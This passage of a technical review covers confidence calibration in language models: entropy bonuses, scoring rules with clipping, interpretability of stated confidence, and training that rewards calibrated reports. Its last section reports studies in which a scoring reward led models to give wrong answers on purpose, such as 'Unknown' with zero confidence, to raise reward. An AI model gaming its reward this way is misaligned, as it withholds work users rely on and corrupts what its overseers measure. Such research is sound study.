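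| Adaptive bonus, threshold 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.7% |
| Upper clipping limit of 28% | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Lower clipping limit of 12% | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| Lower clipping limit of 28% | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |

The threshold is a target rather than a hard floor. Entropy ended below the higher threshold, which matched the model's entropy before training. The threshold also applies to an average over all tokens, so entropy can still be close to zero at individual steps. If a model chooses evenly among eight tokens at one step in ten and is certain at the other nine, its average entropy is about 0.21 nats. Such a model could meet a threshold of 0.2 and still give the token "0" a negligible probability whenever it states its confidence.

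Accuracy varied by only about three points across these methods, and other experiments disagree on whether the bonus helps. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) found that a well-chosen fixed coefficient improved on GRPO and that an adaptive one did better still. In *DyJR* (2026), average accuracy was 29.7% with a standard bonus and 29.8% without it. A review, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), notes that researchers have obtained strong results both with and without an entropy bonus.

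*Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) examined runs in which the reward suddenly collapsed and found that entropy rose sharply at the same time, so high entropy alone does not show that training is going well.

### Penalising confident mistakes

An entropy bonus spreads probability regardless of what turns out to be right. *CDE* (Dai, Song et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that draws its most probable token and makes a mistake. Entropy depends on the whole distribution, so the bonus is the same whichever token the model draws. For two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.33 nats in either case.

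An alternative to the entropy bonus, called a curiosity bonus, measures how surprising the model's own response was by averaging −ln p over the tokens it wrote, where p is the probability the model gave each token. A token at 90% contributes 0.11 and a token at 10% contributes 2.30. The software scales this bonus and caps it at a fraction of the reward's size so that an unusual wrong answer can't score higher than a right one.

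Suppose right answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, and the bonus counts in full up to a cap of 0.25:

| Response | Average token probability | Bonus | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, unfamiliar | 80% | 0.22 | 1.22 |
| Right, familiar | 95% | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| Wrong, hesitant | 80% | 0.22 | −0.78 |
| Wrong, confident | 95% | 0.05 | −0.95 |

Confident mistakes get the lowest total reward. Dai and colleagues prove that the bonus shifts training so that, among wrong responses, the more probable ones lose a larger share of their probability, and among right responses, the less probable ones gain more.

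The curiosity bonus was tested on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base. Under ordinary GRPO, right responses were more probable than wrong ones at first, but the difference shrank and eventually disappeared. With the bonus, the difference lasted throughout training. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 48.2% to 50.6%, but only when the bonus was strong early on and then dropped away. With a constant bonus, accuracy stayed at 48.2%.

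Other methods are selective in different ways. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) directly increases the penalty for confident mistakes, and entropy fell more slowly than under GRPO in the first 20 training steps. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) discards tokens that look like noise and protects the other low-probability tokens. The argument for this is similar to the one for a sampling cut-off.

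### What happens to stated confidence

Jin et al. and Dai et al. measured only the probabilities of the tokens their models wrote and did not ask the models how confident they were. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that an entropy bonus might improve calibration by discouraging extreme token probabilities, but offers this as an idea, not a result.

Ma and colleagues did measure both kinds of confidence before and after GRPO, in the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. These are averages over five sets of mathematics problems:

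| Confidence | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-based | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token-based | After | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated | After | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

ECE improved for both token probabilities and stated confidence, probably because accuracy rose by 11 points, which brought it closer to the already high confidence. The overconfidence score is supposed to count only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy. Under the paper's formula, it can never exceed ECE, but it sometimes does, so the published figures must use a different weighting. As published, overconfidence rose for token probabilities and fell for stated confidence.

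By AUROC, which is easier to interpret, both kinds of confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and stated confidence ended little better than guessing. Token probabilities and stated confidence can therefore change in different ways. Ma and colleagues did not compare runs with and without an entropy bonus, and no published experiment appears to have varied the bonus and measured stated confidence.

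The one-step formula gives a rough prediction. If the reward depends only on the answer, every confidence number gets the same reward, so the optimum under any positive entropy coefficient is to spread probability evenly over all of them. Reports from 0 to 100 would then average 50%, regardless of the model's accuracy. But the bonus acts only on tokens the model writes during training, so it has no direct effect on confidence reports if the training questions never ask for them.

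Suppose instead that the reward is minus the squared error of the stated confidence, and the claim is impossible. Reporting 5% then earns only 0.0025 less reward than reporting 0%. With an entropy coefficient of 0.001, which developers have used to train forecasting models, the distribution over whole percentages that maximizes reward plus the entropy bonus gives "0" a probability of only 30%, and the average report is 1.5%. A coefficient far too small to keep a wrong answer in use could therefore still make it harder to distinguish impossible claims from unlikely ones by their stated confidence.

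GRPO's scaling would remove most of this effect. If half the responses in a group report 0% and half report 5%, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation increases the difference between them from 0.0025 to 2, so an entropy coefficient of 0.001 hardly matters. The blurring is a risk mainly when developers use the raw reward, or when other parts of the reward vary so much that they outweigh this difference.

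Developers can also reward variety in the stated confidences. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) sorts the confidences in a batch into B equal ranges. A response whose range holds a share m of the batch gets a reward of 1 − B·m, with a minimum of −1. With ten ranges, a response gets 0.8 if its range holds 2% of the batch and −1 if its range holds 30%.

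The aim is to rank answers more finely than is possible with the few round numbers that models usually state. The full method also rewards confidences for falling on the correct side of a cut-off. With this method, users could accept 42.4% of answers to mathematics problems while keeping the error rate among accepted answers to 5%. With an earlier method that scored each confidence separately, they could accept 0.8%.

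The variety reward favours an even spread of confidence, whatever the questions are. If every claim in a batch were impossible, a model that gave each one 0% would get the minimum reward of −1 every time.

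## How a model arrives at the confidence it states

Smoothing, entropy bonuses and sampling cut-offs all act on token probabilities. Whether they also change the confidence a model states depends on how the model arrives at it. A model might base its stated confidence on the probabilities of the answer it has just written, in which case flatter probabilities should lower it. Or it might assess the answer separately, so that stated confidence and token probabilities can change independently.

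*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* tested these possibilities by altering the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Gemma first answered trivia questions. A second prompt showed it each question with the answer Gemma had given and asked it to choose, without any reasoning, one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). Gemma got 77.4% of the questions right, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

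### Confidence forms just after the answer

Gemma processes text in 62 layers. In each layer, every token has an activation, which is a long list of numbers. A step called attention updates each activation with information from earlier tokens, but not later ones.

The experiment relies on this one-way flow. The line break right after the answer comes before the request for a confidence class, so its activation can't depend on that request. If that activation already encodes a confidence, the model formed it before reaching the request. The model might instead work out its confidence only at the end of the prompt, at the colon after which it writes the class.

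The researchers first tried steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to an activation. They took 25 correct answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", and calculated the difference between the two groups' average activations. Adding this difference at the line break raised the confidence Gemma stated for other answers, and subtracting it lowered that confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon. Steering at the token after the line break had no effect.

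In the patching test, the researchers first replaced the input for the answer's tokens with an average taken from other answers, which removed the information about what Gemma had answered. Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activation of one token in one layer at a time. Restoring the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none.

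The researchers swapped activations between questions to test whether the line break stored only the answer, from which a later step could calculate the confidence. When they moved the line break's activation from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one, Gemma stated lower confidence, even though the question and answer in its context were unchanged. The opposite swap raised its stated confidence. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had no such directional effect.

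Finally, they blocked attention between tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed the digit in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control test. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed the digit in up to 21% of cases. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed it in about 20%, and the effect was strongest in earlier layers. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and from there to the colon.

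In the longer ten-class prompt, blocking the direct route from the line break to the colon had no effect. More than a hundred tokens lay between them, and the information could probably travel through those instead.

The line break had the same role when the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100 and when they gave Gemma mathematics problems and MMLU questions. It also had this role in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering was weaker in that model. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers, patching and swapping worked, but overwriting the line break with an average did not disrupt the model's reports. Information about confidence was spread through the end of its reasoning, so the model could still get it there.

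The researchers did not test whether rewording the prompts changes these results. The prompt also begins by introducing an answer the model gave earlier, which might itself trigger an assessment. Because patching one token recovered only a quarter of the confidence, the researchers describe this route as dominant but not necessarily the only one.

### Token probabilities explain little of the report

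The same paper measured how well the answer's token probabilities predicted the stated confidence. It summarized their logarithms in six ways: the average, the lowest, the highest, the variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. The activation at the line break explained a further 38%.

The probabilities came from the prompt under which Gemma wrote the answers, so the low figure wasn't caused by measuring them in an unrelated context. The researchers also steered, patched and overwrote the token just before the answer. That token's activation directly determines the probabilities of the answer's first token, but none of the interventions affected the stated confidence.

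The 10% figure reflects only straight-line relationships, so the analysis could have missed others. The ratings also varied with the prompt. When Gemma rated the same answers under two prompts, one set of ratings explained only 40% of the variance in the other. Even so, stated confidence is clearly much more than a readout of token probabilities.

Gemma's stated confidence predicted correctness slightly less well than the average log probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

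The result suggests that if a probability floor slightly changes the answer's token probabilities, the stated confidence need not change much. Training with label smoothing or an entropy bonus could still affect that confidence indirectly.

### Round numbers and claims of certainty

When models state their confidence as a number, they use very few of the numbers available. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence in each answer with a whole number from 0 to 100. The questions came from MMLU, the school mathematics test GSM8K, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

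| Model | Most common report | Share of answers | Accuracy of those answers | Different numbers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 15 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro stated complete certainty in more than two thirds of its answers, and about a fifth of those answers were wrong. It therefore gave a wrong answer with complete certainty to about one question in seven.

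The accuracy figures need replication. The paper reports that Gemini got only 75% of the GSM8K problems right and GPT-5.2 only 78%, which is low for models this strong on school mathematics. In all six models, the gap between the most common report and its accuracy grows by exactly four percentage points from MMLU to GSM8K, and by another four on TruthfulQA. Separate measurements are rarely this regular. If the grading marked some right answers as wrong, the models were less overconfident than they appear in the table.

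Other evidence supports the general pattern. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values for film reviews. In an experiment described below, Gemma 4 31B stated a confidence of 100 for over 98% of its answers on MMLU-Pro, a difficult ten-option test on which it got fewer than half the questions right.

These reports show that a model can claim certainty even though its token probabilities are nonzero. Suppose a model assigns 5% of the probability to wrong answers, and then, when stating its confidence, assigns 45% to "100", 35% to "95" and 20% to "90". Dai and Wang used greedy decoding, under which this model would write "100" every time, despite being certain of neither the answer nor the number. The reader would see only the 100, although the average over the possible reports is 96.25%.

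A model can also state the lowest confidence on the scale. Gemma chose "No chance" when the researchers scrambled its answer, even though softmax left the other nine classes with some probability. Because "No chance" covers everything from 0% to 10%, this rating could not distinguish an impossible answer from an unlikely one.

Kim and Kang tried answers taken from a different question, which were plainly out of place. Their five smaller models gave these answers an average confidence of 18%. That average could combine many reports of zero with a few high ones, but it shows that the models did not consistently rule such answers out.

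### Changing the scale

If a model converted an internal probability into a number, changing the range of allowed numbers should only rescale its reports. Dai and Wang tested this with unusual ranges, telling the models each time that the lowest number meant no confidence and the highest meant absolute certainty. About a fifth of the whole numbers in each range are multiples of five. The table shows how often the models chose a multiple of five and how often they gave a number well outside the range.

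| Range | GPT-5.2: multiples of five | GPT-5.2: out of range | Gemini 3.1 Pro: multiples of five | Gemini 3.1 Pro: out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 94.2% | 0% | 96.5% | 0% |
| 0–97 | 89.1% | 0.5% | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| 0–73 | 76.8% | 1.8% | 82.4% | 4.1% |
| 3–38 | 58.3% | 8.6% | 65.2% | 18.3% |

The preference for round numbers weakened but did not disappear. It also persisted under random sampling, with GPT-5.2 choosing a multiple of five 88% of the time on MMLU at a temperature of 1. Dai and Wang suspect that models favour round numbers because these are common in their training text. In the two open models they examined, multiples of five had more than 92% of the probability among the leading number tokens on the standard scale. This shows that the preference is present in the token probabilities, but not that the training text caused it.

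A range of 0 to 20 gave the best results. ECE fell for all six models, from 0.08 to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, with scores on the paper's measure of this rising from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini. However, the shorter range can't express the chances of rare events precisely, because each step is five percentage points. A model that judged a claim to have a 2% chance would have to report either 0% or 5%.

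Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 lowered GPT-5.2's score for separating right answers from wrong ones to 0.69 and Gemini's to 0.58. On this scale, 90 should mean 75% confidence, because it lies three quarters of the way from 60 to 100, but the models kept giving numbers near the top. They seem to use numbers such as 90 and 95 as stock expressions of confidence, much like "very likely", regardless of how the instructions define them.

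### Components that push the number up

Some of the excess confidence has an identifiable source inside the model. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, that answered factual questions and then stated a confidence from 0 to 99. When a model was wrong, the researchers replaced its answer with the correct one and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. In some cases the stated confidence dropped sharply, so the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one.

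They used these cases to find the parts of the network that favoured high numbers such as 85 and 90 over low ones such as 10 and 20. These parts were mostly in the middle and later layers, and they acted at the last token before the number. Removing less than 0.6% of the network's connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers.

The researchers then intervened on ten components whenever a model stated its confidence. On one set of factual questions, steering lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.492 to 0.111. Replacing the components' activity with a fixed average lowered Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.018.

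Llama's result is less impressive than its ECE suggests. After the intervention, its Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), was 0.161. A model that was right 20% of the time and stated 20% for every answer would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. The intervention may therefore have made Llama less confident about everything without helping it recognise its mistakes. A gentler intervention gave a worse ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146).

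Zhao and colleagues changed the end of the prompt, while confidence in Gemma first appeared just after the answer. The two findings are compatible if the model forms an assessment early and later components inflate it before the output. But the studies used different models and prompts, so this remains a guess.

### Correctness or commitment

The internal assessment may also concern something other than whether the answer is correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that could decline to answer multiple-choice questions. Stated confidence helped predict when the models would decline, even after the researchers controlled for token probability, but it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

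Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examined this difference in eight models. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. Later, it was shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well the stated confidence predicted that choice and how well it predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, test and prompt, the AUROC averaged 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. Token probability did not predict either one reliably better than the other.

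Some difference would appear even if stated confidence were perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model states 60% for half its answers and 80% for the rest, and is right exactly that often. If it withholds every answer at 60% and gives the rest, its confidence perfectly predicts which answers it withholds, with an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC for correctness is only 0.62, because 60% of the withheld answers are right and 20% of the others are wrong.

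Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should have predicted nothing. Kumaran also ran the reverse test, removing from token probability what it shared with stated confidence, and the remainder still predicted correctness (0.69).

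The same pattern appeared inside Gemma 4 31B. Activity just after the answer, before the prompt offered any option to withhold it, predicted whether the model would later withhold the answer with an AUROC of 0.94. The same activity predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Steering the model along an activity pattern specific to stated confidence also changed how often it withheld answers.

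Part of a model's stated confidence may reflect how likely it is to stick with its answer. This could explain some of the variance in Gemma 3's stated confidence that token probabilities did not. The argument assumes that token probability is a good measure of the evidence for an answer, which is doubtful for models that reason first. Their reasoning has usually determined the answer before they write it, so the answer's token gets almost all the probability. In four of seven comparisons with reasoning models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did.

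### Which signal is better calibrated

Direct comparisons have favoured each signal in turn. *Just Ask for Calibration*, as mentioned earlier, found GPT-4's stated probabilities better calibrated than its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found the opposite for five small open models on MMLU-Pro:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
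| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |

On four easier tests, the difference was usually close to zero or in favour of stated confidence. The habit of reporting the same few high numbers would produce this pattern. The figures in the table imply that these models' stated confidence averaged roughly 85% to 98%. A model that always states 90% has an ECE of zero on a test where it gets 90% right, and 0.65 on one where it gets 25% right.

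The language of the question can have a similar effect. In November 2026, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* compared stated confidence with token probability in seven models on AfriMMLU, a set of MMLU questions professionally translated into 16 African languages. Stated confidence had the higher ECE in those languages but not in English. The difference held for six of the seven models.

The two signals came from separate prompts, and the models chose the same option under both for only 73% of the African-language questions. The difference in ECE remained among questions with matching answers, so changed answers do not explain all of it. The difference was small on AfriXNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

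Stated confidence and token probability were both poor at identifying mistakes in the African languages, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.60, compared with 0.71 and 0.82 in English. Adjusting the stated confidences with a curve fitted to known answers cut their ECE to 0.04. But the adjustment kept the answers in the same order, so stated confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance.

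### Why the comparisons disagree

Differences in models and questions explain some of the disagreement, but the method of measurement alone can reverse a result. In Kim and Kang's experiment, described earlier, token probability ranked the answers much better when measured in the prompt that had produced them than when measured after the bare question. The stated confidences were the same in both comparisons, with an average AUROC of 0.702. That was higher than the AUROC of token probability after the bare question, but not in the original prompt.

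Counting only clear reversals, the better signal changed in eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set when judged by ECE, and in eight when judged by AUROC. Most of the effect came from the wording of the instruction. Telling the model to reply with a short guess, without mentioning confidence, shifted the ECE comparison by 0.175. Moving the label "Answer:" from the user's message to the model's reply shifted it by 0.031.

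Under expected calibration error (ECE), which prompt gives better calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. Token scores were mostly too low after the bare question and too high in the original prompt. The original prompt therefore tended to give better calibration when a model got more than half the questions right, and never did when it got fewer than half right. Two research teams using the same model could reach opposite conclusions because one chose harder questions.

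The confidence a model states can depend on how an answer is worded. Kim and Kang gave models two correct forms of the same answer, such as a common name and an alias, and the more standard form received 11 percentage points more confidence on average. By comparison, correct answers received less than 6 points more than plausible mistakes made by another model. In 46% of these pairs of right and wrong answers, both received exactly the same confidence.

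Some differences arise even later, when software processes the results. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, rescaling the answer options' probabilities to sum to one changed the ECE of token probability by an average of 0.149. Some replies also lack a readable confidence number. With one wording of the prompt, Mistral 7B gave a readable number for only 0.2% of film reviews, though it usually did so with other wordings. If a study drops the unreadable replies, it compares token probability with stated confidence on a small and possibly unusual set of answers.

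## Training stated confidence with a clipped scoring rule

Without special training, models tend to report the same few high confidences whether or not they are right. To train these reports directly, developers can have the model answer a question and state its confidence. Software checks the answer, and a scoring rule computes a reward from the confidence and the result. One common rule gives an infinite penalty when a report of 0% or 100% turns out to be wrong, so developers cap the penalty. The cap partly determines what a report of 0% means.

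### Two rules that reward honest reports

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence q. Each answer is either right or wrong, so p means the share of right answers among all those the model can't tell apart by their chance of being right.

The logarithmic rule gives a score of ln q if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. The Brier rule subtracts the squared error, which is (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. The table shows both as penalties:

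| Report | Log, right answer | Log, wrong answer | Brier, right answer | Brier, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite | 0 | 1 |

Both rules are proper, which means that the best report on average is the true probability. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected score is p·ln q + (1 − p)·ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is:

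p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q))

The slope is positive while q is below p and negative once q is above it, so the score peaks at q = p. For the Brier rule, the expected penalty simplifies to:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest when q = p.

Some scoring rules that look reasonable are not proper. One example is a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.42, but reporting 100% gives only 0.30, so the model would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

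### Betting on a scale from 0 to 10

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic rule to train Llama 3 8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The model wrote an answer, then stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training treated the answer as fixed and adjusted only the confidence, so that it would not push the model to change its answers.

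Dividing the reported number by ten gives q, so a report of 0 or 10 can lead to the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. The researchers therefore set q to 0.001 for a report of 0 and to 0.999 for a report of 10. The paper's printed formula omits this adjustment for a wrong answer given with full confidence, so the calculations below follow the paper's text instead.

On TriviaQA, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63%. The table compares the original model with the trained one on four tests:

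| Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.586 | 0.859 |
| QAMPARI | 0.532 | 0.082 | 0.605 | 0.695 |
| MedQA | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.508 | 0.665 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.543 | 0.639 |

The researchers trained a separate model for QAMPARI, whose questions have several correct answers. Another table in the paper gives an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.727 for what appears to be the same test. They used the model trained on TriviaQA for the medical and common-sense questions. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before on both, but its calibration didn't improve on CommonsenseQA.

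The size of the gain also depended on the model. After the same training, ECE was 0.026 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.092 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.130 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.148 for Qwen 2.5 3B. Qwen 2.5 3B, the smallest model, had the worst calibration but the highest AUROC, at 0.907.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a small separate network to predict from Llama 3's internal activity whether its answers were correct. On TriviaQA, the network reached an ECE of 0.019 and an AUROC of 0.817. The original model therefore already held much of the information needed to judge its answers, though its stated confidence reflected little of it.

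### When it pays to report zero

In their prompt, Bani-Harouni and colleagues define a reported confidence of 0 as certainty that the answer is wrong, but their reward also favours 0 for some answers that could be right.

Consider a model choosing between 0 and 1 on the ten-point scale. If the answer is wrong, reporting 0 improves the score by ln(0.999/0.9), or 0.104. If the answer is right, reporting 0 lowers the score by ln(0.1/0.001), or 4.605. The two choices are equally good when:

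p / (1 − p) = 0.104 / 4.605

This gives p = 2.2%. Below that probability, the model gets the best expected score by reporting 0, so claims with a 2% chance of being true get the same number as impossible ones. By symmetry, reporting 10 has a better expected score than reporting 9 when the chance of being right exceeds 97.8%. A perfectly trained model could therefore report certainty for a group of answers of which nearly one in 45 is wrong.

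The limit depends on the rule, the clip and the scale. This table shows the probability below which 0 is a better report than the next number up:

| Scoring rule | Scale of 0 to 10 | Scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Log, no clip | 0% | 0% |
| Log, clip of one in a million | 0.9% | 0.11% |
| Log, clip of one in a thousand | 2.2% | 0.39% |
| Brier | 5% | 0.5% |

The Brier rule needs no clip, because its penalty never exceeds 1. The best answer under it is the nearest available number, so the best answer always changes halfway between one number and the next. The clipped logarithmic rule is stricter at the ends of the scale, but elsewhere the two are similar. For example, the best answer under the logarithmic rule changes from 1 to 2 at 14.5%, close to the Brier rule's 15%.

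Bani-Harouni and colleagues argue that the clip "can be disregarded in practice" if it is small enough. Their concern is that all confidences between zero and the clip earn the same reward. This causes no problem on their scale, which has no values between 0 and the clip of 0.001. It would cause a problem on a scale with steps of a tenth of a percentage point, where reports of 0% and 0.1% would earn the same reward.

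They are largely right about average calibration. If a model reports 0 only for claims with less than a 2.2% chance of being true, the error within that group is at most 0.022. But the clip has a large effect on what 0 means. The 2.2% limit is 22 times the clip, and a smaller clip lowers the limit very slowly because the limit depends on the logarithm of the clip. Even a clip of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would leave a limit of about 0.05%.

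Without the clip, a report of 0 would make sense only for an impossible claim, since a single exception would bring an infinite penalty. The clip makes that penalty finite, so 0 can also be a good report for a very unlikely claim. A floor on the scored confidence therefore makes the model more likely to write 0, even though a floor on token probabilities keeps every token possible.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

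Rewarding Doubt leaves the model's answers alone, but developers often want to improve accuracy and calibration in the same training run. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts the Brier penalty from the usual reward for a right answer:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At full confidence, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. At zero confidence, both earn 0.

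The model always does best to give the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has probability p of being correct, reporting that probability honestly earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which rises with p. Giving an answer the model knows is wrong and reporting 0 avoids any calibration penalty, but it earns 0.

The logarithmic rule doesn't have this property. Adding it to the same reward gives an honest model p + p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p) on average, which is often negative:

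| Chance that the best answer is right | Average reward, Brier | Average reward, log |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

If the best answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model loses 0.19 on average by answering honestly, but it can score 0 by writing nonsense and reporting zero confidence.

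Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough reward for right answers prevents this if the scoring rule's penalties are bounded. Clipping bounds the penalties of the logarithmic rule. Under their condition, a clip of one in a thousand would require a reward of at least ln 999, or about 6.9, for a right answer, compared with 1 in RLCR. A clip of one in a million would require about 13.8. In joint training, a smaller clip makes a report of zero more meaningful but also requires a larger reward for right answers.

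They tested RLCR on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B. One version trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. The researchers removed some of the relevant paragraphs during training so that the model would meet questions it could not answer reliably. The last two columns average six other tests, including mathematics and science:

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tests, ECE | Other tests, AUROC |
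|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR reduced accuracy only slightly and made stated confidence far more informative, although its ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still high. In a separate run on mathematics problems, its ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the ordinary reward.

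RLCR models also write an analysis of what could be wrong before they state a confidence. When the researchers told the HotpotQA model to skip this analysis, ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinarily trained model to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward explains most of the improvement.

In the model trained only for correctness, the average probability of the answer's tokens separated correct from incorrect HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72. But its ECE was 0.36, which Damani and colleagues attribute to the model usually settling on an answer while it reasons.

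### Deliberate mistakes

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models actually learn to give wrong answers on purpose. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 with several rewards, including the logarithmic one above and a version of RLCR with twice the Brier penalty. With the double penalty, an honest report earns p(2p − 1) on average, so a deliberate mistake earns more whenever the best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. For the logarithmic reward, that threshold is about 65%.

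These are the accuracies on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed at random:

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers + Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers + double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers + log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Right answers + weakened log | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

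The drop was largest in relative terms for hard questions, as the theory predicts. In some cases the model wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When Tan and colleagues removed the reward for right answers and kept only a scoring rule, accuracy fell to nearly zero on every dataset, whichever rule they used.

The weakened version multiplies the logarithmic term by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. A deliberate mistake can then beat the best answer only if that answer has a very small chance of being right. Among answers with more than a 1 in 203 (0.5%) chance of being right, a likelier one always has a higher expected reward. Clipping the confidence at that value would completely remove the incentive to make deliberate mistakes. Tan and colleagues suggest this clip for practical use, but the model kept its accuracy without it.

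A model doesn't always learn to make deliberate mistakes when the reward favours them. On hard problems from the mathematics collection BigMath, accuracy was 32.3% with the ordinary reward and 31.9% with the double Brier penalty, even though deliberate mistakes would have earned a higher reward on many of those problems. On DeepMath, another mathematics collection, the same penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero, including on problems the model would otherwise have solved 53% of the time. Tan and colleagues don't establish exactly when the behaviour appears.

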